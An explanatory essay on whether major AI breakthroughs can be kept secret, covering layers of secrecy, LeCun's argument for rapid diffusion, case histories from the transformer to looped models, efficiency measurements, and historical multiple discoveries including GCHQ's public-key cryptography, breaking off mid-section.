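# Can major AI breakthroughs stay secret for long?

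## What could be kept secret, and what would count as "for long"?

Artificial intelligence developed as an open science. As late as 2017, Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu who regularly presented their latest work at conferences, posted it on preprint servers and sometimes released the code. The leading companies now disclose much less. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models. They know even less about the systems that companies run only internally.

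Researchers disagree about whether such a company could keep a major breakthrough secret. A breakthrough here means a result that gives its holder a capability no other group has, whether it comes from a new idea, a larger computer or better engineering. Some think secrecy is nearly hopeless, because each result is a small change to work that everyone has read, and rivals soon match it. Others think a leader can read everyone else's papers, publish none of its own and stay ahead long enough to matter. The answer depends largely on what "secret" and "for long" mean, which depends on what is being hidden.

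### How developers make a model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers call these strengths weights, and a trained model is in effect a very long list of them. Developers begin with an architecture, the network's wiring plan. Most use some version of the transformer, a published design that helps a model pick out which parts of a text matter for understanding the rest. They then collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations is called training compute, and it has probably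 passed 10<sup>26</sup> in the largest runs. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Outputs are judged by people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by whether the answer is correct. A leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

An imitator therefore has access to the architecture in outline, which is public, and can buy chips if it has the money. It cannot look up the recipe, which includes the choice and proportions of data, the settings at each scale, and the tasks and rewards used in post-training. The recipe may also be becoming more valuable, since Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from size alone.

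### Five things a laboratory can hide

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", including code, science, data and capabilities. Secrecy can similarly be divided into five layers.

The first thing a laboratory can keep secret is that a result exists, by not mentioning the remarkable system it has trained. The second is the system's capability. The laboratory may admit that the system exists but not say how good it is, even with a product on the market. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a company could sell a weaker version and keep the full one for itself.

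A developer can also keep its method secret, meaning the architecture, data and training procedure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls such insights "algorithmic secrets" and suggests that developers probably neglect the security of these secrets more than the security of weights. The weights are a separate layer because they are a file. Someone who copies the file can run the model without knowing how it was made, while someone who knows only the method still has to pay for the training run.

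The last layer is the know-how needed to rebuild the system, much of which is never written down. An engineer who has watched fifty training runs fail has a sense of which warning signs to take seriously, and takes it to the next job. The law does little to prevent this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that trade-secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience.

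Some of these layers are public for OpenAI's GPT-5, and others are secret. Customers can use the model, so its existence is public and anybody can test what it does. OpenAI has kept the weights and much of the method to itself. Even Bengio and colleagues, who could draw on more than 100 experts, say only that OpenAI "likely" trained it with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Less is public about Anthropic's "Model 2". Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the model in a risk report that August and rated it above its Claude Mythos 5, but gave the public no access. Outsiders therefore know that Model 2 exists but have only the company's word about its capability.

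How much is a hidden method worth? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this across 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

where *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and *c* is its training compute. The term δ captures progress that the whole field shares in a given period, ν captures the lasting efficiency advantage of one developer (the "secret sauce"), and ε takes up whatever is peculiar to a single model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made compute about 7.5 times more effective. Secret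 sauce mattered more among smaller models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each unit of compute as others did.

On these figures, a rival with too few chips would stay behind even with a stolen recipe, while one with plenty of chips could do without most of it. But the method can miss a breakthrough. The equation gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, so a discovery that a company made halfway through would end up partly in ε, which accounts for between 32% and 47% of the variation, depending on which models one counts. The data also exclude any system that nobody outside the company has heard of.

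### Secrecy period and lead time

The secrecy period is the time between a laboratory getting a result and outsiders learning of it. It differs from lead time, which is the time between one group reaching a capability and the next group reaching the same level. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4, so the secrecy period was roughly half a year for the public. That figure doesn't measure how long competitors then needed to build something as good.

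Suppose a laboratory called Alder reaches a new capability in January and tells nobody until October. A second laboratory, Birch, working from the same public papers, reaches the same level in June and starts selling a product in August. Alder's lead time was five months and its secrecy period was nine. Anyone who went by the announcements would have concluded that Birch got there first.

Now suppose Alder publishes a full description in February. Birch starts copying it that week but has to find chips, assemble data and repeat several failed runs, so it doesn't succeed until the following January. This time the secrecy period is one month and the lead time is twelve. Bostrom explains in economic terms that because copying an idea takes time and effort, its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after giving the idea away.

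Each layer can also stay secret for a different length of time. If Alder had shown a demonstration in February but withheld the paper, the breakthrough's existence would have stopped being secret that day, while the method could have stayed secret for years, possibly well after Birch had matched the result another way. A claim that a breakthrough "leaked within weeks" therefore means little unless it specifies which layer leaked.

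No fixed number of months counts as "long", so a sensible measure is what the holder can do in the time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that some of the researchers interviewed thought a company that kept a capable model internal could use it to speed up its own research. If so, a lead is long once it lets the company reach the next breakthrough before anyone has matched the last one. A regulator would instead compare the lead with the time it takes to notice a new danger and respond.

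### LeCun's argument

In March 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that AI breakthroughs would not stay secret for long. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman asks whether he can imagine a breakthrough discovery in AI followed by something like the Manhattan Project. LeCun says no. He expects continuous progress rather than a single event, and "whenever one breakthrough occurs, it's going to be widely disseminated really quickly", probably within industry first. He argues that others do not need the details, because knowing that something is possible is enough to justify investing in it. He cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which he says others reproduced within three months. He adds that people take what they know with them when they change employers.

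The argument rests on four premises, which can be true or false separately:

1. Results are small steps from public work, so many groups stand close to any given advance.
2. Rivals catch up fast once they try.
3. Knowledge escapes, through departing staff and by other routes, whatever the company's policy.
4. Outsiders can see what is happening, at least well enough to know that there is something to match.

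LeCun does not state the fourth premise outright, but his examples depend on it. He says that others knew transformers and language models were possible "because it's deployed and then it's getting reproduced". A model that is never deployed gives rivals no such evidence, so the argument then depends more on the first premise. If everyone is one step away, somebody may take the step without any prompting, as Birch did in June. If both premises fail, rivals have neither a nearby starting point nor a reason to hurry, and the case for rapid spread depends on leaks. Even if information travels as fast as LeCun supposes, the group that receives it will still need the compute.

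He has since restated the view more strongly in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that secretive groups slow themselves down, that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas, and that a problem someone can solve in secret was probably not very difficult. That last claim is hard to test, since any secret success would count as proof that the problem had been easy. He also concedes that as work moves from basic research towards application, it depends more on know-how specific to a company's own infrastructure, which a company that wants to keep its edge will not publish. The concession is a large one, because much of what makes a frontier model better than its predecessor is surely of that applied kind. LeCun was also not a neutral party in 2024. Meta was giving away the weights of many of its largest models, and in the 2024 interview he called the concentration of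 power through proprietary AI a bigger danger than any other. This is a reason to check each of his premises, but not to reject them.

By contrast, Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader can pull away without out-inventing everyone else combined, because it can use everything the field publishes as well as advances of its own that it keeps secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes in its model that efficiency gains reach all developers, but it calls that assumption a simplification and allows that a frontier company may be able to stop its innovations from spreading.

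### Why the answer matters

How long an AI advance stays secret determines whether competitors can still catch up. If advances spread within months, customers will have several suppliers of roughly equal quality, and the company that paid for the research will have little time to earn the money back. If they spread more slowly, one firm could collect the profits for years. Bostrom argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but that it could also tighten the race and tempt developers to skip safety measures that would slow them down.

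Safety rules that take effect when a company releases a model don't cover dangerous models that it keeps internal. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources were worried about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a second-hand account of that report, the two companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that the internal debate includes whether future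 frontier models should stay in-house for good, and quotes Anthropic's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Neither account gives test scores to show the size of the gap, and the sources are anonymous. They still revealed that the models exist and roughly how capable they are, but not the methods behind them.

Governments have to decide whether such secrets are worth guarding. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk methods, and cites the handling of classified information, the US Invention Secrecy Act and export controls on weapons technology as possible precedents. If LeCun is right, these restrictions would hamper many researchers and keep an advance secret for only a few months. The case for them would be stronger if rivals could neither see an advance nor rebuild it. If compute still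 explains as much of frontier performance as Mertens and colleagues found for models up to early 2025, a government that wants to preserve a lead has more to gain from controlling chips than from controlling papers.

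## How closely do AI breakthroughs follow published work?

LeCun's case for rapid spread begins with the claim that AI results are small steps from public work. He has applied it to countries as well as companies. When an interviewer asked him in July 2025 whether open research helps rivals such as China, he answered that restrictions would still leave them with access, "just with a delay", as Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reported. The reasons for expecting a short delay come down to an argument in four lines:

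1. A breakthrough *R* consists of published work *P* plus an addition *d*, and *d* is small.
2. Rivals already hold *P*.
3. Anyone who holds *P* can find a small *d* quickly.
4. Therefore rivals will soon hold *R*.

The conclusion follows only if "small" means the same thing in lines 1 and 3. In line 1 it means that little of the design changes, but in line 3 it has to mean that the change takes little work to find. A small change can still be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination is short but hard to guess.

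Suppose *N* changes look equally promising, exactly one of them works, and a rival can test *k* of them a month. On average, the rival will find the right one after about *N*/(2*k*) months. With 1,000 candidates and 20 tests a month, that is 25 months. If the rival learns enough to rule out all but 60 candidates, the average falls to six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show why we need to know how many other changes looked just as promising at the time, as well as whether the parts of a breakthrough were public.

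### The transformer

Until 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent networks, most often a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. It can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth, which wastes the capacity of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first word can also be lost over the 49 updates that follow.

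Several parts of the design that replaced it were already in print:

- **Attention.** Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let a program look back over the whole source sentence before writing each word. The program scores every source word for relevance and takes a weighted average.
- **Residual connections.** He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which made very deep networks trainable.
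- **Layer normalisation.** Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, rescaled the numbers inside each layer to a standard range, which steadies training.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), a team mostly at Google, kept all of this in *Attention Is All You Need* and removed the recurrence. In their transformer every word attends to every other word of the same sentence at once. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query (what the word is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). It then calculates

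$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Multiplying queries by keys gives a relevance score for each pair of words. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the network uses them to average the values. Most of the formula was known, but the team added a step that divides the scores by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of a key, to prevent extreme scores. The team also ran several attention calculations side by side and added a signal for word order, which attention alone ignores. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, the largest version scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than two points above the best earlier result.

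Other researchers were close to the transformer before Google published it in June 2017, and had already begun to drop recurrence. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) described a way to compare pairs of sentences using attention without recurrence. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote it, went on to work on the transformer. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, published by Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook in May 2017, described a translator that also had no recurrence. It combined attention with convolutions, which mix the information of neighbouring words. Google went further by using attention alone for translation.

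This fits LeCun's picture well. But attention had been public for almost three years when Google took that step. Google then published it, so nobody knows how long Facebook would have needed to take it on its own.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI described the training only as large-scale reinforcement learning and hid the raw chains of thought from users. Three published methods led up to o1.

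The earliest method needs no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions before a question. Large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more math word problems.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such steps as training data. The model attempts a set of problems, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails, the researchers give it the answer as a hint and ask it to write a justification. They then train the model on the successful solutions and repeat the process with the improved model.

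In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program grades each attempt, for instance by running code against tests, as Le, Wang and colleagues did in *CodeRL* (2022). In its simplest form the training moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\nabla\log p(s\mid x)\right]$$

where *x* is a problem, *s* is a solution that the model has written, *p*(*s*|*x*) is the probability that the model writes it, and *r* is the reward. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong solutions drop out of the average, and what remains is training on the correct ones. That is nearly STaR, as Zelikman and colleagues pointed out themselves. Here the distance between one published method and the next really is a line of algebra.

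OpenAI has not published how it built o1, so outsiders can only infer what was new. The most likely additions are the scale of the reinforcement learning, the choice of problems, and methods that kept training stable as the chains of thought grew longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

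The best evidence that the public parts were enough comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched o1 within months and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For one version, its researchers used no worked examples. They gave a pre-trained model problems in mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct final answers and a required format. During training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This shows that one could build a comparable system from the published literature, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI used the same method.

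The same paper also shows the problem with line 3. DeepSeek's researchers reported two approaches that had failed for them. In one, a second model graded every step of the reasoning. In the other, the model explored branching lines of thought, much as AlphaGo explores moves. Both had respectable support, and OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) had argued for grading individual steps. Anyone who had read all the published work by the autumn of 2024 would have come across the right answer along with several plausible wrong ones.

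A defender of LeCun can reply that the o1 announcement narrowed the search. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning, and had shown that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. In the terms used above, this made *N* smaller, which would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the model secret.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and later GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Shortly before the September launch, The Information reported that part of the model used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the report as alarmist and said the company had limited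 its use of the technique.

An ordinary transformer passes each token (a word or piece of a word) once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and then produces the next token. A looped transformer passes the intermediate numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces anything, which adds depth without adding weights. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, compares this to a factory with fewer workstations that each work on the product repeatedly. Some safety researchers objected because the work done inside the loop never appears as readable text.

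The idea has a long public history. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied one layer over and over and let the model stop earlier on easy words than on hard ones. Two of them had worked on the original transformer. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, then built a language model around a loop. Its first layers turn the text into a list of numbers *e*, its middle layers repeat the step

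$$s_i=f(e,\,s_{i-1})$$

as many times as the user wants, and its last layers turn the final state *s* into a prediction. During training the number of repetitions varies at random, so that the model learns to work with few or many. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) gives its size as 3.5 billion weights and its training data as 800 billion tokens. With up to 50 loops, it could spend as much computation on an answer as a model with 50 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues called it a proof of concept.

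By the summer of 2026, anyone could download a working looped model. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that its developers trained with a loop from the start. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, explains that it runs a stack of 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the storage of 22. The developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off. Raschka adds that more passes barely improved the results and made training much slower.

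So the technique that The Information had called secret was already in print, and critics soon noticed, including flyingpenguin in a blog post titled *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*. But these critics knew which technique to look up, and it is easy to find precursors of almost any invention once somebody has named it. A reader of the same literature in 2025 would have found plenty of other proposals for cheaper models, most of which no frontier laboratory is known to have adopted.

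The dates partly resolve this hindsight problem. The Nanbeige developers chose looping two months before the report about Astra, and the work on *LoopCoder-v2* is a month older still, so neither group was reasoning backwards from OpenAI's choice. Several groups had independently judged the idea worth a training run, which is stronger evidence that OpenAI's choice was close to published work than a list of precursors compiled afterwards.

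How to make looping worthwhile remained hidden. Even published accounts differ on how much memory and computing power it needs. According to *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), extra loops need not increase memory use, while *LoopCoder-v2* warns that standard implementations store intermediate results for every loop, so memory use grows with each one. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka estimates that Nanbeige does almost twice the computation of a single pass. These comparisons differ because looping itself reduces only the number of stored weights, and any saving in computation has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from needing fewer written reasoning steps.

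OpenAI has said little about its own version. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This suggests a modest amount of looping, but doesn't reveal which layers repeat or how OpenAI trained them. Raschka calls the loop "just a tiny architectural tweak" and doubts that it explains why Astra is good. If he is right, the case supports LeCun less than it seems to, because the part of Astra based on published work would matter least, and the additions that made the difference would still be unknown.

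### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each addition contributed to language models between 2012 and 2023, which case histories cannot show. They used a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs an amount of compute *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). A gain of 2 therefore means that the new method needs half as much compute. They allowed the gain to vary with the amount of compute, whereas earlier studies had treated it as one fixed number for each invention.

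An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient over the period. To find where this gain came from, the team took a small modern transformer and removed or replaced its improvements one at a time, including the way it encodes word order, its normalisation and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most of these improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times because the improvements overlap.

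Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all tiny by current standards, with at most 29 million weights. At an easy performance target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. The advantage grew with scale. When they undid four of the refinements that researchers had made to the transformer since 2017, by contrast, the rate of improvement with scale barely changed. Extending the curves to a typical large budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, gave these figures:

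| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total, and the few other improvements the team counted make up the rest. The 352 figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated a long way from very small models, and the team notes that the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. The team also left out reasoning models and did not test improvements in data.

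Even if the exact numbers are off, the pattern complicates the argument from small additions. A rival that misses a typical refinement loses little and can probably find another that does the same job, but a rival that missed the transformer would have fallen far behind. The transformer changed the published design only slightly yet greatly increased what a given budget could buy, so a small design change can have a large effect.

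The second row of the table is a good test of line 3 because the change involved no new machinery. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to divide it between a larger model and more data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, for the same training compute.

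Gundlach and colleagues trace the original error to mundane causes, including experiments that were too small and a count that left out some of the weights. Everyone in the field could read the 2020 paper, yet the correction, a very small addition, took two years to appear in print. Some laboratory may have found it sooner and kept it secret, since outsiders don't know which rule the developers of many models from that period followed.

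Such additions can also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. A rival with 1,000 candidates therefore cannot sort them on a few chips and has to run large tests, which lowers *k* and lengthens the search. The companies close to the frontier in this sense are mainly the few that can run many large experiments.

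### Recombination in patents and papers

Like AI, other fields build on what exists, and patent records suggest that most inventions rearrange known technologies. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) studied United States patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each patent as a combination of the technology codes the patent office had assigned to it. About 77% of patents carried at least two codes. Roughly 60% introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% reused an old one. These proportions stayed steady, even as the appearance of entirely new codes slowed down.

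The study has its own hindsight problem, because the patent office revises its codes and relabels old patents to match. It also counts only the combinations that inventors chose. There are 161,700 ways to pick three components from 100 known ones, so a competitor who knows that every successful invention is somewhere on such a list still knows very little about where to look.

Scientific papers show a similar mixture of old and new. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often scientists cite the two together with how often this would happen if one shuffled the citations at random:

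$$z=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Pairs with a high *z* are conventional, and pairs with a negative *z* are unusual. The team used each paper's median *z* to measure how conventional it was overall, and a value near the bottom of its range to check for unusual pairs. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited of its field and year. About 9% of papers that were highly conventional overall but contained some unusual pairs became hits, nearly twice the average rate. About 2% of papers with neither quality did.

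That statistical pattern is close to *P* plus *d*, a large conventional base with a small unusual addition. It supports line 1 in fields well beyond AI, although citations measure influence rather than capability. It also counts against line 3, because most papers lacked the unusual addition. If such additions were easy to find, more scientists would presumably have found them.

### Know-how that the papers leave out

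Counting published ideas also assumes that readers can make them work. Training a large model requires choosing settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights and the number of examples in each batch, and a bad choice can make a sound idea fail. Gundlach and colleagues found it "nearly impossible" to scale a transformer with an older training procedure once batches exceeded 128 examples. They cite later work in which the right settings almost closed the gap between that procedure and the modern one, which suggests that a difference that had seemed fundamental for years was largely due to tuning.

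Geiping and colleagues had similar trouble with their looped model, whose first two large runs failed. In one, the internal states of different words became indistinguishable, and in the other, the model learned to ignore the loop. The third run succeeded after they changed the design and its settings. A competitor who knew only that OpenAI used recurrent depth might have to repeat failures like these.

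In this case, though, the researchers published their failures along with the success, which makes practical knowledge public. Each leading laboratory also has years of experience with large training runs, so missing know-how is probably a bigger obstacle to a newcomer than to an established rival. DeepSeek's work on reasoning fits this pattern, since it came from a team that had already built a strong conventional model.

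### Methods that nobody published

All of the evidence so far is limited because it could not include a method that a company developed and never disclosed. Patents and papers are public by definition. Google published the transformer, DeepSeek published a counterpart to o1, and the press reported recurrent depth in Astra.

Omitting hidden methods would matter less if they resembled published ones, but there is reason to think they don't. Suppose a laboratory makes ten advances. Six are small steps from public work, and five of those become known because rivals rediscover or recognise them. The other four build on the laboratory's earlier secrets, and only one of those becomes known. Outsiders would conclude that 83% of the laboratory's advances (five of six) are small steps from public work, when the true figure is 60% (six of ten).

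Unpublished advances that build on one another also undermine line 2. After one such advance, a rival has to find only *d*<sub>1</sub>, but after three it has to find *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub>, and the latest is no longer a small step from work it already has. In 2017 the newest prior work was a conference paper, but the leading companies now publish less, so today it may be an internal document.

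Efficiency measurements can put a rough upper limit on how much progress came from hidden methods. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 3,360 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. They list better data, errors in their extrapolation and a long tail of uncounted innovations as possible causes, and say that some innovations may be less widely known, so unpublished methods could explain part of the gap. But both figures stop in 2023 and rely on publicly described models, as did the estimates of "secret sauce" by Mertens and colleagues. Cryptography, weapons research and other fields whose archives have since opened provide better evidence about methods that stayed hidden at the time.

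## What happened to secret discoveries in other fields?

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Historians call these multiple discoveries. If such discoveries are common, a laboratory gains little by hiding a result, because somebody else will soon find it.

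William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by more than one person in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). In *Social Change* (1924), Floyd Allport summarised Ogburn's view that a culture's stock of materials and ideas makes an invention inevitable, whoever happens to make it. The sociologist Robert Merton took this further in 1961. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he found 261 examples and noticed that scholars had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the norm, and that a discovery with a single discoverer is usually one that others would have made if someone hadn't made it first. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of Merton's arguments among the more plausible, namely that scientists worry about priority because they expect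 that others would make the same discovery.

Many of the listed multiples are only loosely the same discovery. Edison, Swan and Lodygin all have a claim to the light bulb, but people pursuing the same goal can build different lamps. The lists also leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they can't show how often duplication happens. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models confidentially before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer, even with closely related proteins counted as the same. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of successful American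 patent applications.

### How long a rival takes to find the same thing

Suppose *n* rivals are looking for a hidden result and each finds it at a constant rate of *r* a year. The probability that none of them has found it after *t* years is

$$P(T>t)=e^{-nrt}$$

and the average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(*nr*). With five rivals at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is two years. With one rival it is ten. The spread around these averages is wide. A secret with five rivals still has an 8% chance of surviving for five years, and a secret with one rival has a 61% chance.

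Clancy similarly calculates from the measured rates that if an idea has a 2–3% chance each year of being published by somebody else, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67%. But this estimate is for an ordinary idea, and he concludes that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people know will be big.

The model assumes that *r* stays constant, but in early nuclear physics it rose sharply. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one atomic event set off more than one further event. Lev Landau had the same idea in the Soviet Union in 1934, and for nearly five years nobody else did. In January 1939 physicists learned of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and Enrico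 Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the chain reaction within about a week. Szilard's secret had lasted because fission was not yet known, and once it was, the rate of rediscovery rose several hundredfold.

The model also assumes that rivals work independently, but they can make the same mistake. Britain and Germany both measured graphite wrongly during the Second World War and rejected it as a material for reactors. Rivals who can't talk to each other may also end up working on different problems. Clancy reports that during the First World War, scientists cited papers from the other side 85% less than before, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year. Decades later, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of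 work on such problems.

Finally, the model covers only the time it takes to find an idea. It leaves out leaks, the time needed to build something, and the possibility that a rival finds the result and hides it too. The next three cases involve all of these.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In the 1960s, the British armed forces needed so many keys that managing them had become difficult. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought secure communication without a shared secret was impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it.

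Ellis changed his mind after reading an anonymous wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. Ellis wondered whether the recipient of a written message could also help to hide it. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle. The recipient picks a secret number *k*, turns it into another number *x* and sends *x* openly. The sender scrambles the message with *x*, and only someone who knows *k* can unscramble it. Ellis lacked a practical way to do this.

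Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and sends the product *N* to the sender, who turns a message *M* into

$$C=M^{N} \bmod N$$

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. To reverse this, one needs *P* and *Q*, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from a large *N*.

Malcolm Williamson added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. They choose a base and a modulus, say 3 and 17, which anyone may know. One picks the secret number 4 and sends 3<sup>4</sup> mod 17, which is 13. The other picks 6 and sends 3<sup>6</sup> mod 17, which is 15. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, again mod 17, and both get 16. An eavesdropper could solve this small example by trial and error, but not one with very large numbers.

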